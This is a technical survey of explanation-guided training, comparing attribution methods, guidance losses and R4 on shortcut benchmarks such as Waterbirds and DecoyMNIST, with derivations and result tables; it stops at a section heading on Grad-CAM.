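# Choice of attribution method and loss form in explanation-guided training

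## How explanations are used to steer training

Explanation-guided training methods penalise a neural network for relying on the wrong part of its input as well as for giving the wrong answer. The approach is also called model guidance, explanation regularisation or learning from explanations. Researchers have applied it mostly to image classifiers and less often to text models. They usually use it to stop a model from relying on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

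The standard example is a classifier that must tell waterbirds from landbirds, trained on photographs in which nearly every gull floats on a lake and nearly every woodpecker sits in a forest. A network that detects water and ignores the bird will score almost perfectly on these photographs but fail on a gull standing in a wood. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because its loss depends only on the network's answers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem underspecification: when two features reduce the loss by the same amount, nothing in training favours either. The difference shows only on a held-out distribution, meaning test data in which a shortcut such as water no longer correlates with the label or the setting differs from training.

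Explanation-guided training adds information to the loss about which parts of the input the model should use. It needs an attribution map and a mask. The attribution map scores how much each input region contributed to a given output. For a photograph, the map is a grid of numbers, and for a sentence, it is one number per word. Positive scores mark evidence for the output, and negative scores mark evidence against it. The mask labels the regions the model should use with 1 and all other regions with 0. People make masks by drawing boxes or outlines or by marking words, but a model can also turn a text description into a region. *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap et al., 2022) does this with the phrase "a photo of a bird" and CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images.

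### The joint objective

Write θ for the network's weights, A for the attribution map and M for the mask. The network then trains on the sum

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{guide}}(A, M).$$

L_class is the ordinary classification loss. L_guide, the guidance loss, compares the map with the mask and grows as they disagree. The penalty weight λ sets how much this disagreement counts relative to classification error, and λ = 0 gives the unguided baseline, the same model trained without L_guide. Images without a mask add nothing to L_guide, so the designer doesn't have to annotate the whole training set. The formula has hardly changed since *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which used it with an extra term to keep the model's weights small. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) starts from the same sum.

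The choices people make within it have changed. The designer picks an attribution method, and different methods can give quite different maps for the same network and image. The designer also picks the layer at which to compute the map. At the input, the map has a score for every pixel, whereas at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, a common image network, the map for a 224 × 224 pixel image has only 7 × 7 cells. The designer then picks the loss form, which determines what counts as disagreement. Some losses penalize only attribution outside the mask, and others also push the map to fill the mask. Finally, the designer sets the value of λ.

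The guidance loss is a soft penalty. Fel and colleagues write the requirement as a hard constraint (minimise the task loss while keeping the violation at or below ε), then replace it with a weighted penalty, noting that a finite weight may not enforce the constraint exactly. Ross and colleagues see some merit in a soft penalty, since human annotations can be imprecise and a hard constraint would enforce their mistakes too.

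### Differentiating through a gradient

Gradient descent changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. The guidance loss depends on the weights only through the map, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{guide}}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L_{\text{guide}}}{\partial A_i}\,\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial \theta},$$

where i runs over the regions of the input. The last factor exists only if the map is itself a differentiable function of the weights. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, left non-differentiable attribution methods out of their comparison for this reason. Speed rules out others. LIME, a popular method, fits a small linear model to the network's answers on many perturbed copies of one input; Ross and colleagues timed it at 1.54 seconds for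 a small image of a digit, against 0.000045 seconds for a gradient.

The implementation of an attribution map can also prevent differentiation, even when the map is mathematically differentiable. B-cos networks are image classifiers whose architecture yields an explanation along with the answer. Their original implementation excluded part of the explanation from differentiation, so Rao and colleagues had to write a new version before they could train on the explanations.

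Many of the maps in use are built from gradients, and here the cost comes in. Take the simplest, the input gradient $A_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$, where f is the score for one class and x_i a pixel. Its derivative with respect to the weights is a mixed second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial\theta\,\partial x_i$. One training step then runs as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the class score.
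2. A backward pass carries derivatives from the score down to the pixels, which gives the map.
3. The guidance loss compares the map with the mask.
4. A second backward pass runs from that loss to the weights, through everything computed so far, the first backward pass included.

The software computes only the weighted sum of second derivatives that the chain rule requires, without writing out the full table, but it has to keep the intermediate results of the first backward pass in memory until the second one ends. Drucker and Le Cun used this technique in 1992, before it was applied to explanations. They called it double backpropagation and used it to penalise the size of input gradients so that networks would generalise better.

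A small network shows what the second pass can and cannot change. Let $f(x) = v^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The input gradient is

$$\nabla_x f = W^\top (g \odot v),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and g_j is 1 if hidden unit j is active on x and 0 if not. The penalty can shrink unwanted attribution by changing W and v. The gates g are steps, however, with a derivative of zero everywhere except at the jump, so no gradient at all reaches the biases b, even though the biases help determine which units are active and therefore what the map looks like. The same is true of deeper networks made of linear layers and ReLUs, as long as the penalty acts on the raw class score. If it acts on log-probabilities, as in Ross and colleagues' version, some gradient does get to the biases, by way of the softmax that turns scores into probabilities.

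Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) report in *Interpretations are Useful* that gradient-based guidance needs more than twice the memory of ordinary training for the same network and batch size. When they tried the input-gradient penalty on photographs of skin lesions, they had to cut the batch to 16 images. Gradient-based guidance also makes fine-tuning less efficient. Practitioners often freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and train only the last few, which normally avoids the backward pass through the frozen layers, but computing a map at the input requires that pass. Rieger and colleagues instead use contextual decomposition, an attribution method that splits each layer's output into a part due to a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. It does this during the forward pass, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation. Rao and colleagues kept gradient-based maps but reduced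 the computation in other ways. For photographs with several labels, they computed the map for one randomly chosen label at a time, and they found that moving the map to a later layer could make training up to twice as fast.

### Scoring the map

Two metrics dominate the evaluation of maps. The energy share is the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the mask. Papers call it EPG, for Energy-based Pointing Game, and Rao and colleagues also use it as a loss. With $A_i^+ = \max(A_i, 0)$,

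$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_i M_i A_i^+}{\sum_i A_i^+}.$$

The other metric, intersection over union or IoU, needs a threshold τ, which Rao and colleagues choose on held-out images. Let S be the set of regions with attribution of at least τ. Then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S \cap M|}{|S \cup M|}.$$

The energy share and the IoU both run from 0 to 1, but they can disagree sharply. In an image of 100 cells where the bird covers 20, putting all the attribution on one cell of the beak gives an energy share of 1 and an IoU of 0.05. If instead every bird cell scores 1.0 and every background cell 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 gives an IoU of 1, but the energy share is 20/36, or 0.56, because faint attribution adds up over a large background. A flat map would get an energy share of 0.2, the bird's share of the image, so an energy share means little without the mask size or the baseline's score. The energy share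 also leaves out negative attribution, so a forest that counts heavily against "waterbird" does not lower it.

Energy share and IoU measure plausibility, the agreement between an attribution map and what people marked as relevant. Faithfulness, which some papers call fidelity, is the agreement between the map and what changes the model's output. Testing it requires changing the input. Dembinsky and colleagues, for instance, replace regions with an average value and check whether high-scoring regions affect the output sooner and more strongly than low-scoring ones.

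When the bird classifier relies on water, a map that highlights the lake is faithful but implausible. If the map highlights the gull while the output still depends on the lake, it is plausible but unfaithful. The second case is the worrying one for explanation-guided training, because the guidance loss directly optimizes plausibility and affects what the model uses only indirectly, if at all.

### Waterbirds-100 and DecoyMNIST

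To see whether the model itself has changed, researchers need data with a known shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) or land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest) from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other birds count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the images in each class have the matching background. Petryk and colleagues used the same procedure to make a harder version, Waterbirds-100, in which every training image has the matching background, so two of the four combinations of class and background are absent from the training set.

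| Images | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, original Waterbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 56 | 1,057 |
| Training, Waterbirds-100 | 3,694 | 0 | 0 | 1,101 |
| Validation, both versions | 467 | 466 | 133 | 133 |
| Test, both versions | 2,255 | 2,255 | 642 | 642 |

When the training set includes 56 images of waterbirds on land, a method can correct the shortcut by giving those images more weight. In the perfectly confounded version, bird type and background always match, so the images and labels don't determine which of the two the model should learn to classify. Petryk and colleagues used this ambiguity to train for either task on the same images, with different text descriptions to supply the regions. Fel and colleagues were still testing on perfectly confounded Waterbirds in November 2026.

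The main metric is lowest-group accuracy (most papers write "worst-group"), which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background the model handles worst. Overall accuracy can be high even when a model fails completely on some groups. For example, a model that answers "landbird" to everything gets 78% of the test images right but has a lowest-group accuracy of zero.

Averages are also hard to compare between papers. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, Petryk and colleagues weight all four equally, and Rao and colleagues count every test image once. A model that detects only the background would score 95% on the original Waterbirds by the first method and 50% by the other two. Worst-group figures also need checking, because Rao and colleagues always use "worst group" for waterbirds on land, even though their unguided B-cos model did worse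 on landbirds on water (37.2%, against 43.4%).

The validation split contains all four groups in both versions, so anyone who uses it to pick λ or a stopping point has information about the test distribution that someone facing an unknown shortcut would lack. Rao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a split that contains only the two training groups. Petryk and colleagues tuned on the original Waterbirds, with its balanced validation images, and carried the settings over.

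DecoyMNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is smaller and cleaner. Every image has a 4 × 4-pixel grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y for the digit y, so a 0 has a white square and a 9 has a dark grey one. In the test images, the shade is random. An unguided network with two small hidden layers reached 99.6% accuracy on the training images but only 55% on the test images. The same architecture reached 96% on ordinary MNIST. Because the researchers placed the squares, they know exactly which pixels the mask should exclude.

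In both datasets, the shortcut and the relevant features occupy different pixels, so a mask can separate them. Petryk and colleagues note that their approach applies only to biases that can be separated from the relevant features pixel by pixel. A colour tint over the whole image, one of the shortcuts that Dembinsky and colleagues test, covers both the object and the background, so a mask cannot isolate it.

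### From one penalty to comparative studies

Before deep learning, researchers trained text classifiers on "annotator rationales", passages that a person marks as the reason for a label. By 2016 they were doing the same with neural networks built for text. In 2017 Ross and colleagues introduced a more general method, a penalty on input gradients that works for any differentiable model, and others soon replaced the gradients with different maps, such as Rieger and colleagues' contextual decomposition. Doubts soon followed, as a study of visual question answering found that random masks helped about as much as human ones, and a later paper, *VisFIS*, tied the gains to maps that are faithful as well as plausible. Both papers appear in an annotated roundup that Quintin posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. Quintin is interested in the subject because many proposals for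 aligning AI would use interpretability to steer training, and attribution maps, though crude, already allow experiments. Most early papers tested one method in one setting, so their results were hard to compare. In 2023 Rao and colleagues compared attribution methods, layers and losses on two large collections of real photographs. Dembinsky and colleagues have since compared guidance objectives across three kinds of shortcut, with separate tests for accuracy, reliance on the shortcut, plausibility and faithfulness.

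## Penalties on input gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest guidance losses use a gradient as the attribution map and penalise only the attribution outside the mask. Let $\bar M_i = 1 - M_i$, which is 1 on the features the model should ignore. The loss is then

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_i (\bar M_i A_i)^2,$$

and the designer still has to choose A.

### The input-gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues take the gradient of the summed log-probabilities,

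$$A_i = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\sum_k \log p_k,$$

where p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The sum gave slightly more stable results than the log-probability of the predicted class alone. They considered pushing up the gradients inside the mask as well, but decided against it. Relevant pixels should have small gradients when an image lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients ought to be.

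On DecoyMNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the network's level on ordinary MNIST. Validation accuracy is unreliable for choosing λ when the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the classification loss and the penalty are about equal. A λ that was off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger one outweighed the classification loss and reduced accuracy to chance.

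The penalty may not need many masks. In a toy set of 5 × 5 colour images, a rule about the corner pixels and a rule about the top row predicted the label equally well. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. With masks on the corners of about 1,000 images, 5% of the set, the penalty made it learn the top-row rule instead. Masks on 50 images were enough when every training batch included some of those images.

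Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, repeated the DecoyMNIST test with their own network and saw accuracy rise from 78.9% to 98.8%. On a version with pictures of clothing, it rose from 58.3% to 89.4%, about the same as without any decoy. On ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion photographs, it didn't rise, going from 88.4% to 88.1%. They also scored how strongly different maps highlight the shortcut. On DecoyMNIST, the score fell to zero for input gradients, the map used in the penalty, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% for LIME. Since accuracy was back at its decoy-free level, the square can't have been affecting the network's predictions very much, and some of LIME's remaining score is probably noise.

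### Saturation

Input gradients can miss a shortcut completely, and a function of two inputs is enough to show how. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + \min(x_2, 1),$$

where x_2 is the shortcut. A small ReLU network can compute this, since min(x_2, 1) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_2). At the point (1, 2) the output is 2. Setting x_2 to zero would lower it to 1, so half of the output comes from the shortcut. But the second term is flat once x_2 exceeds 1, so the gradient at (1, 2) is (1, 0) and the penalty is zero.

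This is called saturation, and it prevents the penalty from both detecting the problem and correcting the model. Suppose a trainable weight w controls how much the network uses the shortcut, so that f = x_1 + w·min(x_2, 1). At (1, 2), the gradient with respect to x_2 is 0 for every w. The penalty is therefore also 0 for every w, so it doesn't lead gradient descent to reduce w.

Gradient times input, $A_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, turns a slope into a contribution. In a linear model it is exactly the amount each feature adds to the output. Its penalty is

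$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_i \left(\bar M_i\, x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2,$$

which doesn't help here, because 2 × 0 is still 0. It also makes the penalty depend on brightness. In DecoyMNIST the square has a value of 255 for the digit 0 and 30 for the digit 9, so the same gradient costs (255/30)², or about 72 times, as much on a 0 as on a 9. A black shortcut would cost nothing.

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be zero far from the decision boundary, but argue that gradients are still the right thing to penalise because they are perpendicular to the boundary and the aim is to move it. This argument has some merit. If some training examples have x_2 = 0, the gradient there is w, so the penalty still pushes w down. Saturation makes the penalty ineffective only if the function is flat with respect to the shortcut at every masked training example.

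### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image or a zero word embedding, and adds up the gradients on the straight line from there to the input:

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The penalty squares these scores outside the mask, as before. In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) passes through the points (α, 2α). The gradient with respect to x_2 is w until α = 1/2 and zero afterwards, so its integral over α is w/2. Multiplying by the change in x_2, which is 2, gives a score of w, which is 1 for the original function. The penalty is now w², its derivative is 2w, and gradient descent shrinks w towards zero.

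The two scores, 1 and 1, add up to the difference between f(1, 2) = 2 and f(0, 0) = 0. Integrated gradients always have this property, called completeness. So if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature, that feature's score equals the whole change in output.

Satisfying a list of such axioms makes a weaker case for integrated gradients than some papers assume when they treat it as the one correct method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions from different sets of axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such proof fixes the class of attribution methods and the path in advance. The axioms don't determine the baseline either, and that choice greatly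 affects a penalty. With a baseline of (0, 1), x_2 runs only from 1 to 2, the function is flat along the whole path, and the shortcut's score is zero again.

### Reducing the cost

For most networks the integral has no closed form, so software approximates it by averaging the gradient over m equal steps. If the gradient is evaluated at the end of each step, x_2 in the example gets a score of 0 with one step, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. The method's inventors recommend 20 to 300 gradient evaluations per input. That is acceptable for explaining one prediction, but training requires it for every example and then requires differentiating the result again. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) cites a report that using integrated gradients made training up to 30 times slower, even with backpropagation through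 only part of the network.

Their own solution is expected gradients, which replaces the single baseline with random training examples and the integral with random sampling:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Here D is the training data and U(0,1) is the uniform distribution. Each training step can draw as few as one pair (x′, α) per example, which requires one extra gradient evaluation. A single draw gives a poor estimate, but the errors average out over many steps, as they do in minibatch gradient descent. Erion and colleagues also avoid loading extra data by using the other examples in the batch as baselines.

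Estimating the integral from a single sample makes the penalty also penalize scores that vary along the path, because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. In the example with a zero baseline, a single draw gives x_2 a score of 2w if α is below one half and 0 otherwise. The score averages w, the exact value, but its square averages 2w² instead of w². The one-sample penalty is arguably better, because positive and negative slopes can cancel in the exact integral, whereas the one-sample version reaches zero only if the gradient for the shortcut vanishes almost everywhere on the path.

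The penalty can still miss the shortcut when baselines are drawn from the data. If half the training examples have x_2 = 0 and half have x_2 = 2, the shortcut at (1, 2) gets an expected score of 0.5. But if x_2 is at least 1 in every training example, the score is 0.

Erion and colleagues found that penalties on expected gradients worked better than the same penalties on plain gradients. In one test, they predicted how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, using a penalty that encouraged related genes to have similar attributions. The penalty improved predictions when applied to expected gradients, but not significantly when applied to plain gradients. However, their penalties encourage attributions that are smooth, sparse or similar across related features, and none of these tests used a mask to remove a known shortcut.

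A different way to save time is to change the network so that the integral becomes trivial. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the bias from every layer. With ReLU activations and ordinary pooling, scaling the input then scales the output by the same factor, so f(αx) = αf(x) for any α ≥ 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to x_i shows that the gradient at αx equals the gradient at x. The integrand is therefore constant along the line from zero, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline reduces to

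$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which is gradient times input and takes one backward pass.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs, removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points across three architectures. Gradient times input then matched integrated gradients to within about 1%, compared with an average difference of 79% to 98% in the ordinary networks. In a task with a sparsity penalty, expected gradients needed about 32 samples per example to do as well as the bias-free network, and did slightly better with more. Based on measurements by Hesse and colleagues, using 32 samples to train a ResNet-50 on ImageNet would be about 130 times slower than using their method.

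An exact integral can still miss a shortcut, though. The function f above needs a bias to saturate at 1, so a bias-free network can't compute it, but it can compute g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + min(x_2, x_1). At (1, 2) the output is 2, and setting x_2 to zero lowers it to 1, as before. But x_1 is smaller than x_2 all along the line from the origin to (1, 2), so the gradient for x_2 is zero there and integrated gradients gives the scores (2, 0). These scores satisfy completeness, since 2 + 0 = 2, but they attribute the whole output to x_1. This happens because integrated gradients uses gradients from only one path, along which both features change together.

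### Flat at the training points, steep between them

The input-gradient penalty constrains the slope only at the training examples, so a flexible network can satisfy it by learning a step-like function of the shortcut. In DecoyMNIST, a function that is flat at each of the square's ten shades and rises between them has zero gradient on every training image, yet its output still identifies the digit. Unlike the saturation example, this function satisfies the penalty even though the training data cover the shortcut's full range.

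Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, produced this effect in a small network with two inputs, one of them a shortcut. After training with the gradient penalty, the decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut near each training point but curved between the points, so the shortcut still affected predictions. Strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, straightened the boundary. This makes sense because a function that is flat along the shortcut near the training points, but still depends on it, must change steeply in the gaps between them, and steep slopes need large weights. But weight decay flattens the function in every direction, so the network also becomes less sensitive to the features it ought to use.

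They prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over smooth functions. Let r measure how quickly the functions vary. Even if the derivative for the shortcut is exactly zero at every training point, changing the shortcut by δ can change the output by an amount proportional to rδ. Reducing this effect requires a smaller r, which makes the whole function smoother.

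Their alternative is to skip the attribution map and train the model on perturbed inputs. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{class}}(x) + a\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \kappa} L_{\text{class}}(x + \bar M \odot \xi),$$

where ξ changes each irrelevant feature by at most κ and a is a weight. In the running example, κ = 2 lets x_2 range from 0 to 4, so the output ranges from 1 to 2 and the worst case exposes the shortcut. For this kind of training they prove the bound

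$$|f(x_1, x_2 + \delta) - f(x_1, x_2)| \le 2\,C\,r\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}.$$

C is the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any input to the nearest input on which the model has low loss. δ_max is the largest such distance to a training point, and f_max is the largest output. If training covers the range of the shortcut well, C is small and the output can't change much, even for functions that vary quickly.

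Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

- Avg-Ex averages the loss over random noise in the irrelevant features.
- PGD-Ex searches for a bad perturbation with seven steps of gradient ascent. It may miss the worst one.
- IBP-Ex pushes whole intervals of input values through the network and computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the output. The ranges become too wide to be useful in large networks.

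All three work poorly when there are many irrelevant features. In a linear model with D shortcut features that each equal the label, and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K, Avg-Ex gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10 and D = 90, that weight is 0.1, and the shortcut weights add up to 0.9.

The experiments used a harder DecoyMNIST in which the decoy fills half of the image and switches sides at random. In the Plant dataset, the task is to classify leaves as diseased or healthy, and ordinary networks rely on the nutrient solution behind the leaf. ISIC consists of images of skin lesions, and about half of the benign ones have a coloured patch next to them. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on the worst-performing group. The groups are the labels in the first two datasets and the combinations of label and patch presence in ISIC.

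| Training | Half-image DecoyMNIST | Plant | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 17.6 | – | – |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| PGD-Ex + input-gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| IBP-Ex + input-gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

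Integrated gradients did much worse than plain gradients here, so its better theoretical properties did not make it a better penalty. The test compared the two directly, with masks, but only on one dataset with one small network. One possible reason for the result is that integrated gradients multiplies each score by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the penalty has little effect on pixels close to the baseline.

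On half-image DecoyMNIST, the combined methods did far better than either part alone. Heo and colleagues explain this by comparing the gradients on the two halves of the image. With the gradient penalty alone, the gradient on the decoy was tiny (0.0023) but still 26% of the size of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had shrunk both. With IBP-Ex alone, the gradient on the decoy was much larger (6.7) but only 5% of the size of the one on the digit. The combination kept the decoy gradient small both in absolute terms and relative to the digit gradient. On the ISIC images, training took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training with the gradient penalty, 2.2 times with IBP-Ex, 3.5 times with the two together and 7 times with PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty.

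### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Robustly right for the right reasons, or R4, keeps the gradient penalty but applies it to a neighbourhood of each training example. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, define the guidance loss as

$$L_{\text{guide}} = \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \left\|\bar M \odot \nabla_x f(x + \bar M \odot \xi)\right\|_2.$$

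This is the largest gradient for the irrelevant features at any point within a distance ε, changing only those features. At (1, 2) in the running example, the gradient for x_2 is zero as long as x_2 stays above 1, so the penalty is zero for any radius up to 1. With a larger radius, the ball includes points where x_2 is below 1 and the gradient is 1, so the penalty is 1. A staircase is also penalized once the radius reaches from a flat part to the next climb.

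A small R4 loss limits how much the shortcut can change the output, and the mean value theorem shows why. Suppose x′ differs from x only in irrelevant features and lies within ε of it, and suppose the loss is δ, so that the irrelevant part of the gradient is never larger than δ in between. By the theorem, some point z on the line from x to x′ satisfies

$$f(x') - f(x) = \nabla f(z)\cdot(x' - x).$$

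Since x′ − x is zero for all relevant features, only the irrelevant part of the gradient contributes, and so

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta\,\|x' - x\| \le \delta\varepsilon.$$

ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, but integrating the gradient along the line gives the same result. With ε = 2 in the example, δ is 1 and the bound is 2, while the true change is at most 1.

Ghitu and colleagues derive a weaker bound, δε(1 + ε/2), from a Taylor expansion. In their proof, they claim that because the gradient is at most δ throughout the ball, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is "trivially" at most δ too. This is false in general. The function (δ/b)·sin(bt) has a slope of at most δ, but its second derivative reaches δb, or 100δ when b = 100. The argument also doesn't apply to ReLU networks, which have no second derivative at the kinks.

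The bound is still true, since it is larger than δε, but their argument from the extra term, δε²/2, fails. They say R4 is better because combining IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty leaves this term uncontrolled, but the mean value theorem gives a bound without it. They also argue that for a linear model with k irrelevant features, limiting the change in output to τ only limits the size of the irrelevant weights to √k·τ/ε. The factor √k appears because they bound one weight at a time. A perturbation that moves all the features at once, in proportion to their weights, gives a bound of τ/ε. The case for R4 over the earlier methods therefore rests on the experiments.

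The maximum in R4 is as hard to compute as the one in Heo's loss, so the three variants approximate it. Rand-R4 samples random perturbations and keeps the largest value found, Adv-R4 searches with gradient steps, and Cert-R4 uses interval bounds on the gradient. The first two can underestimate the maximum, so only Cert-R4 can guarantee an upper bound on it.

The variants also do not match the loss they are supposed to approximate. The printed formulas use the largest difference between the gradient at x and the gradient at a perturbed point, whereas the loss contains the gradient itself. This does not matter in the saturation example, where the gradient at (1, 2) is zero. But for f = x_1 + x_2 the gradient is the same everywhere, so the difference is zero even though the model relies fully on the shortcut. Taken literally, Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 would also need an ordinary gradient penalty at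 x.

### How R4 performed

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on six datasets. DecoyMNIST has the original corner squares this time, and DecoyDERM adds similar squares to skin images. DecoyIMDB contains film reviews. In its training set, every positive review starts with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while in the test set one of the two words appears at random. Plant and ISIC are the same as above, and Salient ImageNet contains photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. One of the baselines averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, because gradients at single inputs are noisy in standard networks. The numbers are again lowest-group accuracy in percent.

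| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyDERM | DecoyIMDB | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided baseline | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Smoothed-gradient penalty | 85.3 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 | – | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| IBP-Ex + input-gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
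| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 |

Average accuracy follows a similar pattern on DecoyMNIST, where the input-gradient penalty reached 92.2% and Cert-R4 reached 97.0%. On Salient ImageNet, Adv-R4 matched the unguided baseline's accuracy of 99.1% and raised a measure of reliance on the relevant regions from 48.5 to 68.5. The plain gradient penalty raised that measure only to 51.6 and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

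The advantage of Cert-R4 is clearest on the data with artificial squares. On ISIC, its standard deviation across runs was 9.2 points, so its 0.6-point lead over the best earlier method is not evidence that it is better. Rand-R4 scored highest on ISIC, but its results on Plant varied by 29 points between runs. Cert-R4 also depends heavily on the architecture. Its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers added or removed layers, and they report no Cert-R4 results for the two larger networks, ResNet-18 and the language model BERT.

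They then varied the masks on DecoyMNIST and DecoyDERM. On DecoyMNIST, Cert-R4 kept its accuracy when most of the masks were missing and collapsed only when there were none. Errors in the masks were more harmful. Enlarging the masked-out region was worst, because the penalty then also suppressed relevant features. Moving the region also hurt, especially where the squares were large, but shrinking it hardly mattered. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that practitioners should prioritize mask quality over quantity. That is plausible for a shortcut that looks much the same in every image, since a few examples are enough to identify it, but less certain for shortcuts that vary, such as natural backgrounds.

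This experiment's comparison between methods is flawed because the researchers reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. The older methods got much worse with fewer masks, but in the first run, with weight decay fixed, the accuracy of every method that used weight decay barely changed with the number of masks. On DecoyMNIST, changing the weight decay quickly lowered accuracy for all methods except Cert-R4, which they had trained without it. They suspect that in many earlier studies weight decay was mainly responsible for removing the shortcut, or was at least indispensable. This fits the staircase argument, and it makes a comparison of gradient penalties hard to interpret unless weight decay is tuned separately for each penalty and for the unguided baseline.

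## Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

The penalties described so far act on a map of the input pixels. Most earlier studies that guided image classifiers used Grad-CAM, which computes a coarser map at a convolutional layer, usually the last one. In most modern image networks, Grad-CAM and gradient times input do nearly the same calculation at different depths.

### The Grad-CAM formula

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps. Each one is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a pattern, such as feathers or ripples, appears at each place in the image. Write $U^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map k in cell (i, j), Z for the number of cells in a map, and f for the score of one class before the softmax. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute the attribution map in four steps:

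1. A forward pass gives the feature maps and the score f.
2. A backward pass carries derivatives from f back to the chosen layer and stops there.
3. Averaging the derivatives over all the cells of a feature map gives that map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial U^k_{ij}}.$$

4. The attribution map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

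$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k U^k_{ij}\Big).$$

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image by interpolation.

Suppose the last layer has only two cells, one over a gull and one over the lake behind it. One feature map responds to feathers and has the values (3, 0), and another responds to ripples and has the values (0, 4). Let the waterbird score be the sum of the two maps' averages, which is 1.5 + 2 = 3.5. The derivative of the score with respect to each map value is 1/2, so both weights are 1/2 and the attribution map is (1.5, 2). The gull's energy share is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43.

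Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only the evidence for a class, because they took negative values to be mostly evidence for other classes in the image. When they used the maps to locate objects in ImageNet photographs, leaving out the ReLU raised the error rate from 59.7% to 75.0%.

### Grad-CAM as gradient times input

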